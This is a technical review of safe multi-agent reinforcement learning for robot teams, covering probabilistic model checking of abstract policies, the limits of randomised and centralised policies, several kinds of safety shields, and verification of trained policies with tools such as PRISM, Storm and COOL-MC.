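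A model checker can find such policies by using value iteration to minimise the sum of battery use and weighted risk, and repeating this with different weights. If each percentage point of risk counts as less than two-thirds of a unit of battery, the policy with the lowest sum takes the short route both ways. Between two-thirds and 1, it takes the short route out and the long route back, and above 1 it takes the long route both ways.

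Going out the long way and back the short way is never the best choice. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the first and third policies in the table uses 7 units of battery on average, with an average risk of 0.07. That is the same battery use as the second policy, with less risk. Policies may randomise like this, and Junges and colleagues call those that never do *deterministic*.

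A randomised policy can meet a limit on average use and still defeat the limit's purpose. If the battery holds 8 units, the coin-tossing robot meets an average limit of 7, but it needs 9 units on half of its trips and runs flat. An engineer who wants every trip to stay within capacity has to ask for a deterministic policy or include the battery's charge in the state, so that the properties can cover running flat.

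Riley also reports that the available tools work poorly with more than two objectives at once, so the synthesised policies are guaranteed to meet only two. The plant has three requirements, and more if each robot gets its own limits. He suggests building a second model that contains only the chosen policy and checking the remaining properties on that, but warns that possibly none of the synthesised policies will pass. PRISM also accepts queries that set fixed limits on several quantities and optimise one. This suits a safety requirement better, because the engineer already knows the limit and doesn't need to see how much battery the team could save by breaking it.

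### What the printed York models leave to chance

Riley's thesis includes PRISM models for three environments: an irradiated plant, a building with cameras, and a search-and-rescue site with unstable ground. Every printed movement command in all three has a single outcome with probability 1, so only the policy can be random in such a model.

As in the six-room plant, a deterministic policy that finishes with probability at least 0.80 therefore always finishes. A randomised policy can be designed to abandon one patrol in five and still meet the threshold.

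The model of the larger plant, with eight patrol points, shows that this could be advantageous. Its risk block adds 0.1 whenever a robot enters or leaves the irradiated area (points 3 and 4) and 0.2 whenever a robot moves between those two points. A completed patrol includes at least three visits to each point and ends with both robots outside the area, so its total risk is at least 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. But the robots can get stuck at point 7, from which they can go only to points 4, 5 and 6. The printed model allows four visits to each point, so if the robots use up all the visits to those three points and both end at point 7, neither can move. They can reach this state with a total risk of 0.8 and without visiting points 0 to 3.

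If the team completes 80% of its patrols and deliberately gets stuck in the rest, its average risk is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.12, lower than that of any team that always finishes. The thesis's query for this plant doesn't require the team to complete even 80% of its patrols, so an expert who picked the lowest-risk policy in its Pareto set would get a team that doesn't complete the patrol.

A total of 1.2 also can't be a probability, so the printed risk figures are on some other scale and can't be compared with the thesis's limit of 10% without a conversion. They barely distinguish between routes either, because every completed patrol visits the irradiated points six, seven or eight times, which gives a total of 1.2, 1.4 or 1.6 whatever the order of the visits.

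For these models, synthesis is route planning with two quantities to keep low. The result is useful because PRISM checks every possible sequence of moves, which no person could do. But it provides no assurance about chance events such as a failed sensor or a jammed door. A probability threshold can cover these only after the engineer writes them into the commands.

### One policy in a thousand

The Imperial method's abstract games involve chance, because the cameras may or may not detect an agent. El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 joint policies and checked each with Storm, and one met all the constraints. The proof for that policy is as good as if an optimising algorithm had found it, since Storm computes the policy's probabilities in either case. However, an engineer can draw different conclusions from a failed search depending on which method was used.

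If one policy in 1,000 is acceptable, a random sample of 1,000 has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of containing no acceptable policy, so the experiment could easily have found none. Assuming independent draws, one success gives a 95% confidence interval for the true share of about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

Failing to find an acceptable policy in even a very large sample is weak evidence that none exists. A robot that must make the right choice out of four at each of 20 junctions has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, deterministic policies, and only one of them works. A sample of 1,000 has about a one in a billion chance of including it. Value iteration finds it in 20 sweeps, because it works backwards from the goal and settles each junction once. Riley makes the related objection that methods that test candidate policies one after another may not find a safe policy even after a long search.

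Sampling does have an advantage for the Imperial method, which checks safety on a pessimistic game and success on an optimistic one. The same policy has to pass both checks, but ordinary value iteration optimises a policy for one model at a time. With sampling, the engineer can check each candidate policy on both games.

A sensible compromise is to run value iteration on each requirement separately before sampling. If the best achievable probability that all agents reach the goal is below 0.8, no joint policy can meet that requirement and the search is pointless. Even if each requirement is achievable on its own, there may be no policy that meets them all. These runs would also show how close the accepted policy comes to the best achievable value for each requirement. Its expected reward is 7.80 against a required 7, but the search doesn't show whether the best safe policy would have an expected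 reward of 7.9 or 8.5. The method is meant to let the user choose from a Pareto set of safe policies, but in this experiment the set contained only one.

### One decision-maker, several robots

In an MDP, a single policy chooses every move and can use the model's complete state, so each robot's move in a team may depend on everything that any robot knows. The Imperial method uses Markov games, but El Mqirmi and colleagues also define each agent's policy as a function of the full state.

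A real team may be unable to carry out such a policy. Suppose a leak has contaminated either Hallway A or Hallway D, each with probability 0.5. Robot 1 can sense which one. Robot 2 is on the far side of the plant, has no radio contact, and must go through one of the hallways now. The model checker reports that the team can avoid the leak with probability 1 by sending robot 2 through whichever hallway is clear. But robot 2 can't follow that policy because it doesn't know where the leak is. If it chooses A with probability q, it avoids the leak with probability 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5, whatever q is. The proof is correct about the model, but no pair of separate policies can raise the real team's probability above 0.5.

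A radio link closes most of this gap. If a message from robot 1 gets through with probability 0.9, and robot 2 guesses when it doesn't, the probability rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. An engineer can add the link to the model, but must also stop the policy from using information that no message carried.

Randomised policies cause a similar problem. A central policy might toss a coin to decide which robot enters room 4, so that both wear out at the same rate. If each robot tosses its own coin, half the time both go in or neither does. They need a shared source of randomness, such as a list of random numbers that both receive before they leave.

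The published plant avoids these difficulties because nothing in its model is uncertain. The policy is a fixed list of moves, so each robot can follow its own part of the list and needs information about the other only to keep the moves in order. This would change if an engineer added a chance of damage. The best policy might then have robot 2 take over when robot 1 breaks down, so robot 2 would need to know about the breakdown. Riley and colleagues use independent learners but constrain them with a policy derived from a fully observable model.

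Synthesising separate policies directly is much harder than solving an MDP. For a mission of fixed length, the time needed can grow exponentially or worse, and for missions of unlimited length no algorithm can solve every case. Checking is still easy, because once each robot has its own policy based only on what it can observe, the whole system is again a Markov chain. An engineer can also test whether a central policy ever requires different moves from a robot in two situations that the robot can't tell apart. If it never does, the robots can carry it out separately.

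The central result is always useful as a bound, because if even a decision-maker with complete information can't keep the risk below the limit, no team of separate robots can.

Simultaneous movement is easier to model than partial information. PRISM can make several robots move in one step if their commands share a label, but this increases the number of choices in each state. If each robot has six moves, two robots have 12 choices when one moves at a time and 36 when they move together. For three robots, the numbers are 18 and 216.

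### When to treat other agents as opponents

An MDP also assumes that all the agents the policy controls will cooperate. A stochastic game drops this assumption by giving different players control over different choices. PRISM-games supports both turn-based games, where one player moves in each state, and concurrent games, where players choose at the same time without knowing each other's choices.

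The difference affects the result. For example, a robot and a contractor's vehicle must each use Hallway A or Hallway D. They collide with probability 0.2 if both pick A and 0.6 if both pick D, which is narrower. If they pick different hallways, they don't collide.

| Assumption about the other driver | Robot's best choice | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | The hallway agreed in advance | 0 |
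| Chooses first, and the robot can see the choice | The other hallway | 0 |
| Chooses at the same time and tries to collide | A with probability 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Chooses second, having seen the robot, and tries to collide | A | 0.20 |

In the third row, the robot picks A three times out of four because the risk is then 0.15 whatever the driver does (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15). In a turn-based game, value iteration takes the best value in the robot's states and the worst in the opponent's. In a concurrent game, it has to solve a small table like this one for every state in every sweep, which takes much longer.

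Contractors are modelled as opponents, even though few of them try to hit robots, because nobody can justify a probability for what they will do. A guarantee against the worst behaviour covers every other behaviour too. The same argument applies to other people, to another company's robots, and to teammates that are still learning. The verified policy describes what a learning teammate should eventually do, not what it does during training.

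But if we treat every teammate as an opponent, most team tasks become impossible. No strategy for robot 1 can guarantee that the patrol is completed if robot 2 refuses to move, or that the team's total risk stays below 0.20 if robot 2 keeps going into room 4. It makes more sense to treat a teammate as an opponent when verifying an individual robot's safety and as a partner when verifying the team's task. An engineer can also limit the opponent to the actions that the constraints allow a learning teammate. The resulting guarantee is less pessimistic and remains valid while the teammate learns, as long as the constraints hold.

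### How fast the model grows

The calculation that gave at most 147,456 states for the six-room plant gives much higher bounds for the larger York models.

| Robots | Points to visit | Values per counter | Combinations of positions | Combinations of counters | States at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 36 | 4,096 | 147,456 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 64 | 65,536 | 4.2 million |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 64 | 390,625 | 25 million |
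| 3 | 11 | 4 | 1,331 | 4.2 million | 5.6 billion |

The second and third rows describe the same plant. An extract in the main text of Riley's thesis caps each counter at three, while the full printed model caps it at four, and this change makes the bound six times as large.

Riley names the number of abstract states and the number of agents as the main causes of growth. In these models, the visit counters contribute far more than the robots' positions. On the largest map, three robots have 1,331 combinations of positions, but the counters have 4.2 million combinations of values. A fourth robot would raise the bound to 61 billion, and a twelfth point would raise it to 29 billion. An engineer who wants a smaller model should therefore look first at the history it records, such as visit counts.

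Value iteration stores at least one number per state. At eight bytes each, 5.6 billion states need about 45 gigabytes, and Riley's computer had 32. He still ran an experiment on the map with eleven points, so presumably either the reachable part of his model was much smaller or PRISM's compressed storage could hold the model. He never used more than three agents and did not establish the upper limit. If the program runs out of memory, the user learns nothing about whether a safe policy exists.

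### Making the problem smaller

Symmetry is the simplest remedy. If two robots are identical, "one at point 2 and one at point 5" can be a single state, regardless of which robot is at which point. With eight points, this reduces the 64 combinations of positions to 36. On the map with eleven points, two robots are light and one is heavy, so only the light ones are interchangeable, and the bound falls from 5.6 billion to about 3 billion. The reduction grows with the number of identical robots. But the model no longer records which robot is which, so it can't add up the risk for robot 1 separately. The engineer therefore can't set limits on individual robots to stop one of them from taking all the radiation.

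Statistical model checking avoids storing the states. The program simulates many runs of the model under a fixed policy and counts how often harm occurs. The number of runs depends on the precision required, not on the size of the model. Estimating a probability near 0.3 to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 8,000 runs. In the Imperial experiment, Agent 2's capture probability is 0.297 and its limit is 0.3, so the estimate has to be within 0.003, which takes about 90,000 runs. The result is an estimate that may be wrong, not a proof, and rare events need a great many runs. The method also needs a policy to test, so it can't by itself show that no safe policy exists.

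Compositional verification divides the system and checks each part separately. In the larger plant, one robot could take points 0 to 3 and the other points 4 to 7. Each robot's model would then have about 4 × 5⁴ = 2,500 states, compared with 25 million in the joint model. Each half contains one irradiated point, so each robot's risk total is at least 0.6, and together they can achieve the minimum of 1.2.

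With the figures in the printed model, the two halves of this division need at least 74 units of battery between them. A joint policy can finish using 60, with the same total risk, if one robot goes round seven of the eight points three times while the other looks after point 0. The first robot uses 48 of the 60 units and receives all the radiation. Minimising the team's totals favours this policy, even though the division shares the danger equally. The separate checks exclude some efficient policies, but in this case the excluded policy is also very unfair.

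Robots that share a hallway can't be checked in complete isolation. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineer proves each robot safe under a stated assumption about the other, then proves that the other meets that assumption. If robot 2 blocks the hallway with probability at most 0.02, and the probability that robot 1 comes to harm while the hallway is clear is at most 0.05, then robot 1's probability of harm is at most 0.07. This bound doesn't require the two events to be independent, but it may be too high, and the excess grows as the engineer divides the system into more parts.

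Assumptions that depend on each other need particular care. Suppose two robots follow the rule that each stays out of the hallway whenever the other stays out. Both can enter at once without breaking the rule, because neither stayed out. To keep both robots out, the rule must refer to earlier steps. Both robots start outside, and each stays out at the next step as long as the other has stayed out so far, so neither can be the first to enter. But the proof covers only robots that follow this rule, and a learner that is still trying random moves will follow it only if something prevents it from entering the hallway.

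## Constraining the learners: removed actions, shields and divided tasks

Premise 4 is that the constrained learners stay within the verified policy, both during and after training. A learner that explores will eventually try a move that breaks the rules, so engineers have to block it. They can remove the move from the robot's list of actions, give that part of the job to another robot, or install a shield, which checks each action before the robot carries it out.

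### A doorway with room for one robot

Two robots stand on opposite sides of a narrow doorway, and each can enter or wait.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | Safe |
| Enters | Waits | Safe |
| Waits | Enters | Safe |
| Enters | Enters | Collision |

If both robots choose at random, they collide with probability 0.25 each time, although neither has an action that is dangerous in itself. An engineer who considers one robot at a time can leave both action lists unchanged, which allows the collision, or delete "enter" from both, which prevents the collision but leaves the robots stuck.

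Dividing the tasks between the robots avoids the problem. If robot 1 gets every task that involves the doorway, the engineer deletes "enter" from robot 2's list of actions only, and neither robot has to track what the other is doing. However, robot 2 then can't use the doorway even when robot 1 is at the far end of the building or has broken down. A shield can let either robot through if it has enough information about both.

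### What removing an action does

In the York method, engineers delete the state-action pairs that violate the abstract policy. This is simple for a learner with a Q-table, because the robot can't choose an action that has no entry, whether it is exploring or using what it has learned. The check adds no computation while the robot is running. Riley sees it as a drawback of shields that they have to stay in place after training.

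The deletion has to be permanent, though. Q-tables often start with zeros, and a robot never updates the entry for an action it can't take. Suppose the permitted actions in some state have estimated values of −0.4 and −0.7 because they use up battery. If an operator later restores the full list of actions, the deleted action still has its initial 0, which is now the highest value, so the robot takes it.

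Removing actions is harder when each action is only a small movement. In Riley's experiment in the Unity game engine, the agents move forwards, backwards, left and right, so there is no "go to the next room" action to remove. His diagram of the constraints instead marks areas of the building as inaccessible. This keeps an agent out of those areas but doesn't restrict what it does elsewhere.

### Permitted moves, repeated too often

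Deleting forbidden moves doesn't limit how often a robot makes a permitted one. In the six-room plant, a seventh visit to room 4 breaks the risk limit even by the safest route. Suppose a robot next to room 4 has two permitted moves, one of them into the room, and chooses between them at random while exploring. If it makes this choice 12 times in an episode, it visits room 4 at least seven times with probability 0.39.

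The cause is that the abstract model's states differ from the learner's. The model counts visits, so "next to room 4 after two visits" and "next to room 4 after three visits" are separate states, and the policy can allow a visit in one and not in the other. A learner that knows only its position can't tell them apart, so the engineers lose the count when they translate the policy into permitted moves for each position.

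Engineers can detect the problem by checking every policy the learners could still follow, not only the one they are supposed to learn. They delete the same actions from the abstract model and use PRISM to compute the *maximum* expected risk over the remaining policies. If that maximum is within the limit, none of these policies can exceed the limit on average.

In the York models, this check would give false reassurance if the guards that cap the number of visits to each room, such as `visits1<N`, applied only in the model. The engineers must either remove these guards before computing the maximum or enforce them in the simulator and on the real robots. Enforcing them is more useful because, with at most three visits to room 4, and only by Hallway A, the total risk can't exceed 0.09 even if the robots have learned nothing.

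A limit for the whole team brings back the doorway problem. If room 4 has had two visits and both robots set off to make the third, it ends up with four. The robots need a shared counter that reserves a visit before a robot leaves, or separate quotas, such as two visits for robot 1 and one for robot 2. With quotas, each robot counts only its own visits, so this task division still works if the radio fails.

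### The York experiments

Riley's thesis repeats the plant experiment on larger maps, with five training runs for each set-up. A robot's reward for reaching a patrol point is the time since the last visit divided by the number of visits so far, and it is zero once the point has had three visits. Robots also lose reward when radiation damages them.

Map A, the plant with eight patrol points whose PRISM model appears in the thesis, has a risk limit of 10%. Over 300 episodes, two unconstrained Q-learners repeatedly exceeded this limit, even late in training. With the constraints, the risk stayed at about 7% throughout. The constrained robots had less battery left than the unconstrained ones until about episode 200, when the constrained robots' results improved sharply.

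If the engineers only removed actions, a steady 7% from the start is surprising for robots that are still exploring. The zero reward for a fourth visit can't explain it, because it only discourages robots that have already learned from it. Either the constraints left the robots very little choice on this map, or the software also limited repeated visits in a way the thesis doesn't describe.

Riley tested the same constraints with three learning algorithms on Map B, which has six points, one of them irradiated, and a limit of 20%. Independent Q-learners ignore each other's choices. In Team-Q, the robots learn the value of joint actions. WoLF-PHC gives each action a probability and changes these probabilities faster when the robot is doing badly.

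| Algorithm | Battery left | Final risk | Last episode in which a battery ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 64% | 15% | 130 |
| Team-Q | 51% | 10% | 60 |
| WoLF-PHC | 68% | 11% | 100 |

No run went over 20%. Riley concludes that the constraints work with different algorithms without removing their individual strengths. But the differences in risk also show that the constraints didn't confine every team to the verified policy. That policy is a fixed list of moves with a single total risk, so if all three teams had followed it, they would have finished with the same risk. At least two teams did something else, so the proof about the policy doesn't explain why they stayed under the limit.

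The constraints also failed to prevent flat batteries during training. Riley promises that the safety requirements will hold throughout learning, but that the functional requirements will hold only after the robots have converged, and he treats battery use as functional. But a flat battery is also a safety problem if someone has to fetch the robot. For the battery requirement to hold from the first episode, there must be a rule that sends a robot out while it still has enough charge.

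Map C shows how the method can divide work among different types of robots. Three of its eleven points are irradiated. The two light robots use little battery, while the heavy one is better protected from radiation. Riley gave each robot its own battery use and risks in the PRISM model. The resulting policy sent the heavy robot on short trips, almost all to irradiated points, while the light ones covered the longer distances. After 20 episodes, no battery ran out in any of the five runs. The risk was mostly between 8% and 15% and settled at about 11%, below the 20% limit.

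The division came from the verification, since Riley didn't specify which robot should go where. It also made learning easier, because each robot had fewer places to consider and met its teammates less often.

In the Unity experiment, three agents moved through a building with surveillance cameras and one flag in each of its nine rooms. They had to collect at least six flags while keeping the total risk of detection below 30%. They learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that trains a neural network in small steps so that the agent's behaviour doesn't change abruptly. A curiosity bonus rewarded them for actions with unexpected results, which encouraged them to explore.

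The abstract policy gave two flags each to two agents and three to the third. In all five runs, the agents learned to collect these seven flags over 1,400 episodes, and Riley reports that the risk varied erratically but never exceeded 30%. Early on, the agents got in each other's way near the starting point. Although they had different rooms, two of them had to use the same hallway, h3.

The policy also left little room for repetition. The camera in h3 detects an agent with probability 0.10, and the one in h5 with probability 0.05. Two agents use h3 and one of them also uses h5, so if each passes the cameras on its route once, the total is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25. One more trip through h3 makes it 0.35. Three agents with a bonus for exploring apparently never made that extra trip in 1,400 episodes, so here too something other than the list of permitted areas was probably restricting them.

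### Central and factored shields

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. Koenighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the first pre-shielding, where the shield restricts the list of available actions, and the second post-shielding, where it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Removing actions is a simple form of pre-shielding in which the list never depends on what has happened so far.

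ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built a central shield that receives the joint action of the whole team. They start from a coarse model of the environment and a safety requirement in linear temporal logic, such as "the robots never collide", and compute the shield as follows:

1. Mark every state in which the requirement is already broken.
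2. Mark any other state in which the environment can put the team in a position where every joint action leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to mark.
4. In use, let a joint action through if it leads to an unmarked state. Otherwise, replace it with a safe one that changes the actions of as few robots as possible.

Steps 2 and 3 are necessary because acting just before an accident may be too late. If a moving robot needs two steps to stop, the shield has to intervene at least two steps before a collision.

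At the doorway, the central shield allows all three safe combinations and blocks only the fourth. To do this, it has to receive both robots' choices before either moves, so the robots need a reliable radio link. The shield also becomes much harder to compute as the team grows. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't compute one for more than two robots on their grid maps.

Factored shielding uses several shields, each responsible for one region of the map. A robot that wants to cross a border must request to leave one shield and join the next. If either shield rejects the request, the robot takes a default safe action, usually staying where it is. Each shield's size depends on how many robots its region can hold, not on the size of the whole team. In two tasks with four agents, unshielded learners had about 207 collisions in one task and about 14,419 in the other over 20,000 training episodes,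 while learners with factored shields had none.

The default action must be safe for as long as the robot may need it. Waiting in room 4 adds to a robot's exposure, so the engineers would have to put the border outside that room and let a robot enter only when its way out is clear.

Regions can also change as the robots move. In *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding*, shields merge and split according to the state of the environment, so that they don't restrict robots unnecessarily. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how to compute shields while the robots are running. This avoids preparing a shield for every grouping in advance, but the computation has to finish before the next move.

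### Shields that need no radio

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split a central shield into one shield per robot. Each robot must be able to choose from its own list without knowing what the others have chosen, so every combination of permitted actions has to be safe. Their algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries to add further actions one at a time. At the doorway, it might proceed like this:

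1. Start with both robots waiting.
2. Add "enter" for robot 1. The new combination, robot 1 enters and robot 2 waits, is safe, so robot 1 may now enter or wait.
3. Add "enter" for robot 2. One of the new combinations has both robots entering, so the algorithm rejects it. Robot 2 may only wait.

Robot 1 now has right of way. The shield excludes the safe combination in which robot 2 enters and robot 1 waits, because no pair of separate lists can allow all three safe combinations without also allowing the collision. Unlike a permanent division of tasks, this right of way applies only in this state, and robot 2 can have it in another state.

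Each robot must also be able to work out its shield's state from its own observations. The algorithm rejects any added action that would make the next state ambiguous, even if the action is safe.

Melcer and colleagues prove that the separate shields enforce whatever the central shield enforces. On a research poster, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation in a grid world, compared with thousands when agents trained without a shield. The method removes the need for communication, but the problem of size remains because engineers must still compute the central shield first.

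It also requires the robots to share the same observations. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) point out that most real tasks don't meet this condition, and extend the approach to robots that observe different things. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also covers this setting, which is closer to a damaged plant where walls block both cameras and radio.

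Another extension, presented in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025), learns a shield when nobody can supply a model or a safety specification. This would help where the expert's knowledge is incomplete. But a shield learned from data can be wrong about situations missing from the data, and in the York pipeline the proof's value depends on the expert's model.

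### Promises between robots

A robot's shield can allow more actions if a teammate's behaviour is guaranteed. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt et al., 2024) arranges the robots in an order and lets each one rely only on guarantees from those before it. For example, robot 1 is guaranteed to enter the doorway only on odd-numbered steps, so robot 2's shield lets robot 2 enter on even-numbered steps. If a crossing takes one step, the robots can't collide, and both get through. They need synchronised clocks but no messages.

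The order also helps with learning, because robot 1 can train first and robot 2 can then train alongside a teammate whose behaviour no longer changes. But training the robots in sequence takes longer, and robot 1 can't rely on any guarantee about robot 2's behaviour.

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) remove the restriction on order. A contract consists of one promise per robot, and each robot may rely on all the others' promises. To rule out circular reasoning, the algorithm checks the whole contract against the model at once and accepts it only if the resulting lists of actions together satisfy all the promises.

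Their introductory example has the same structure as the doorway, with a team reward that is highest when robot 1 acts and robot 2 doesn't. If each robot may only take actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither can act. If robot 2 promises always to wait, robot 1 can act. Robot 2 could also make a weaker promise, such as to wait until robot 1 has gone through.

During training, a selection algorithm tries different contracts from a library and increasingly uses the ones that bring the most reward. Every contract in the library has already passed the safety check, so a poor choice lowers the reward without making the team unsafe. In the doorway, this would let the team learn from experience which robot should go first. Adalat and colleagues prove that their method can recover the best safe policy, but only if the library contains promises that allow that policy.

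| Shield | What it must observe in use | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Every robot's state and chosen action | A radio link; computation grows exponentially with the team |
| Factored | The robots in each region and those asking to join | Delays at borders; someone has to choose the regions |
| Decentralised, from Melcer and colleagues | Each robot's own view, from which it can work out the shield's state | Some safe combinations; a central shield has to exist first |
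| Ordered promises, from Brorholt and colleagues | Whatever each robot's promise refers to | Someone has to find the promises and a suitable order |
| Contracts, from Adalat and colleagues | Whatever each robot's promise refers to | A library of promises, each combination needing a check |

All five aim to guarantee that the team never breaks the requirement, provided that the model used to compute the shield includes everything that can happen. This kind of guarantee suits collisions better than radiation, because even one visit to room 4 carries some risk. The shield can't directly enforce a total risk of at most 0.20, but it can prevent a fourth visit, so a plant operator could use the York model to find a safe number of visits and a shield to keep the robots within it.

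### The Imperial experiment

The shield in the Imperial method enforces a probabilistic policy. It compares each action with the current step of the abstract joint policy, such as "agent 2 goes from hall A to room A". If the action would take the agent somewhere the policy doesn't allow, the agent stays in place and receives a reward of −1. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it completes the step.

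This shield does limit repetition. Once agent 2 has entered room A, its current step is over, and it can't go back through the door unless the policy's next step requires it. The model checker has already included every crossing in its calculation. However, the shield needs the state of the whole team to track the current step, so it is a central shield with the same need for communication.

El Mqirmi and colleagues trained three agents for 20,000 episodes in the guarded building. Each agent used a neural network in place of a Q-table. They trained a second team on the same abstract policy without the shield, ending the episode with a reward of −1 as soon as an agent broke the policy. A third team learned with no policy. After training, they measured every team's results without a shield. The table gives the averages from five runs of each.

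| Training | Agent 1 caught | Agent 2 caught | Agent 3 caught | All reach the goal | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and shield | 0 | 0.118 | 0.052 | 0.838 | 7.70 |
| Policy, no shield | 0 | 0.126 | 0.053 | 0.829 | 7.55 |
| No policy | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0 | 5.33 |

The first two teams ended up with almost the same behaviour, so the shield's main benefit came during training. Without it, an agent broke the policy in 61% of episodes. This figure counts departures from the policy, not captures, and many may have been harmless. But each one took the team outside the behaviour that the model checker had verified.

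The third team also met all the limits on capture, but Agent 2, which was hardly ever caught, never reached the goal. El Mqirmi and colleagues attribute the low capture rates mainly to agents that didn't try to collect all the flags. The abstract policy improved performance as well as safety, although the third team presumably didn't get the extra rewards for completing steps, which make learning easier.

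In the clearest test of the shield, El Mqirmi and colleagues had the agents act at random, as they might at the start of training. The cameras caught them with probabilities of 0.49, 0.46 and 0.52 without the shield, and 0, 0.10 and 0.07 with it, well within the limits. These may not be worst-case figures, because random agents take so long to get anywhere that they may pass fewer cameras than trained ones.

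### After the shield is switched off

El Mqirmi and colleagues switch the shield off after training, on the grounds that the agents have learned which actions it blocks. For a perfectly trained agent, this is correct. Let V be the value of the best permitted action in some state. An agent that tries a blocked action loses 1 and stays in the same state, where it can still earn V one step later. With their discount factor of 0.95, the blocked action is worth

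−1 + 0.95 × V

which is less than V whenever V is above −20. If V is 4, the blocked action is worth 2.8, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest value will not choose it.

But the agents have only estimates of these values. If the network's errors in some state add up to more than the difference of 1.2, a blocked action can have the highest estimate. During training, the agent would then stay where it is and the penalty would correct it, but once the shield is off, the agent carries out the action.

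Such errors are most likely in states that were rare in training. In the published results, Agent 3 reached the goal with probability 0.874 and was caught with probability 0.052. In the remaining 7% of runs, it was still in the building when time ran out. El Mqirmi and colleagues suggest that the agents sometimes hadn't learned how to act after a teammate was caught, because this had happened too rarely during training. The results for the whole team support this explanation. If the three agents' failures were independent, all three would reach the goal with probability 0.75, but the measured probability was 0.838, so the failures tend to occur in the same runs.

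In those runs, agent 3 lost time, which is harmless in this building. A confused agent could just as well go through the wrong door, and with the shield off, nothing would stop it. The proof still holds for any team that follows the abstract policy, but now only test runs give reason to believe that this team does.

An operator who wants to keep the guarantee after training should keep the shield on, but the version used in training needs changes first. A trained agent always makes the same choice in the same state. If the shield blocks its action and keeps it where it is, it will repeat that choice and stay stuck until a teammate's movement changes the state. A shield for use after training therefore has to replace the blocked action with a permitted one that makes progress. It also needs the team's current state, so if the radio is unreliable, the operator needs a version that each robot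 can run separately.

### Deadlock and lost reward

Constraints in general can leave agents stuck. Melcer and colleagues require a shield to be deadlock-free, meaning the team always has at least one permitted joint action. Waiting counts as an action, so a shield can meet this requirement even if two robots wait at the doorway forever. The logic that Adalat and colleagues use can't rule this out either, because it expresses only what must never happen. A promise such as "robot 2 waits until robot 1 has gone through" still holds if robot 1 never goes.

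Deleting actions can trap a robot more directly. Suppose the verified policy ends with robot 2 entering room 0, so it contains no move by robot 2 out of that room. If the engineers delete every move the policy doesn't use and robot 2 goes to room 0 early, it has no permitted moves left and the patrol can't finish. The engineers can look for such traps by using PRISM to compute the lowest probability of finishing under any policy that remains in the constrained abstract model. If that probability is 0, some sequence of permitted choices prevents the team from finishing. That may be acceptable if the learners soon find a better sequence, but the team must also have a way to finish from every state it can reach.

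Constraints don't always reduce reward. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested two robots on four grid maps, and the central shield led to higher average rewards than no shield on three of them. The shield had removed collisions that disturb learning. Raising the penalty for collisions was less successful, because on two maps independent Q-learners avoided the penalty by giving up on their targets. Factored shields led to lower rewards than the central shield on all four maps, and the largest difference was 38 against 74. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that delays at the borders can cause such losses.

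When a constrained team earns less reward, it matters whether the loss comes from the policy or from how the engineers enforce it. The Unity team left two flags behind because the chosen policy excluded the rooms they were in, so a better shield would not have recovered them. Robot 2, however, waits at an empty doorway only because of the shield's right-of-way rule. A timetable or a different contract would let it through without increasing the risk.

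## Checking the policies that were actually learned

Removing actions or adding a shield restricts what robots may do, but the operator still doesn't know what the robots have learned. In Riley's experiments, the removed actions alone didn't explain why the teams stayed within their risk limits. El Mqirmi and colleagues switch their shield off after training. In both cases, the operator ends up with unverified Q-tables or neural networks.

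Engineers can check the learned policies directly. If they show that the trained team meets the properties in the model, it no longer matters whether the constraints worked or whether the team follows the abstract policy. This covers the part of premise 4 about behaviour after training, but it doesn't cover harm during training, and the result stops being valid as soon as the robots start learning again. Bacci and Parker take this approach partly because it doesn't restrict how the agent trains or how the operator uses it. The other premises are still needed because the check uses the same properties and also relies on a model of the environment.

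### Building the Markov chain of a trained team

Checking a fixed policy is routine once the model exists, but the full MDP may be too large to build in the first place. COOL-MC, a tool that connects reinforcement learning to the model checker Storm, builds only the part that the policy uses. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe the procedure:

1. Start in the initial state and ask the trained network for its action.
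2. Add only the states that can follow that action, with their probabilities.
3. Do the same for every new state until there are none left.
4. Pass the finished chain to Storm, which computes the probabilities of interest.

The tool uses only the network's output, so it works with any type of network. In a taxi task, the full model had 8,576 states and the trained policy's chain had 252. The reduction is smaller when random events can move the agent to almost any state. For an agent avoiding two obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the chain still had a million states, compared with 1.08 million in the full model. But it had 29 million transitions instead of 119 million, which was few enough for Storm to finish the check. The check failed on a 12 × 12 grid.

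*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends the method to agents that take turns. It adds a variable that tracks whose turn it is, and a small program passes each state to that agent's network. In one experiment, three agents collected coins on a 4 × 4 grid. They could knock each other out, and a collision ended the game. The chain had 199 states, and the check took 47 seconds.

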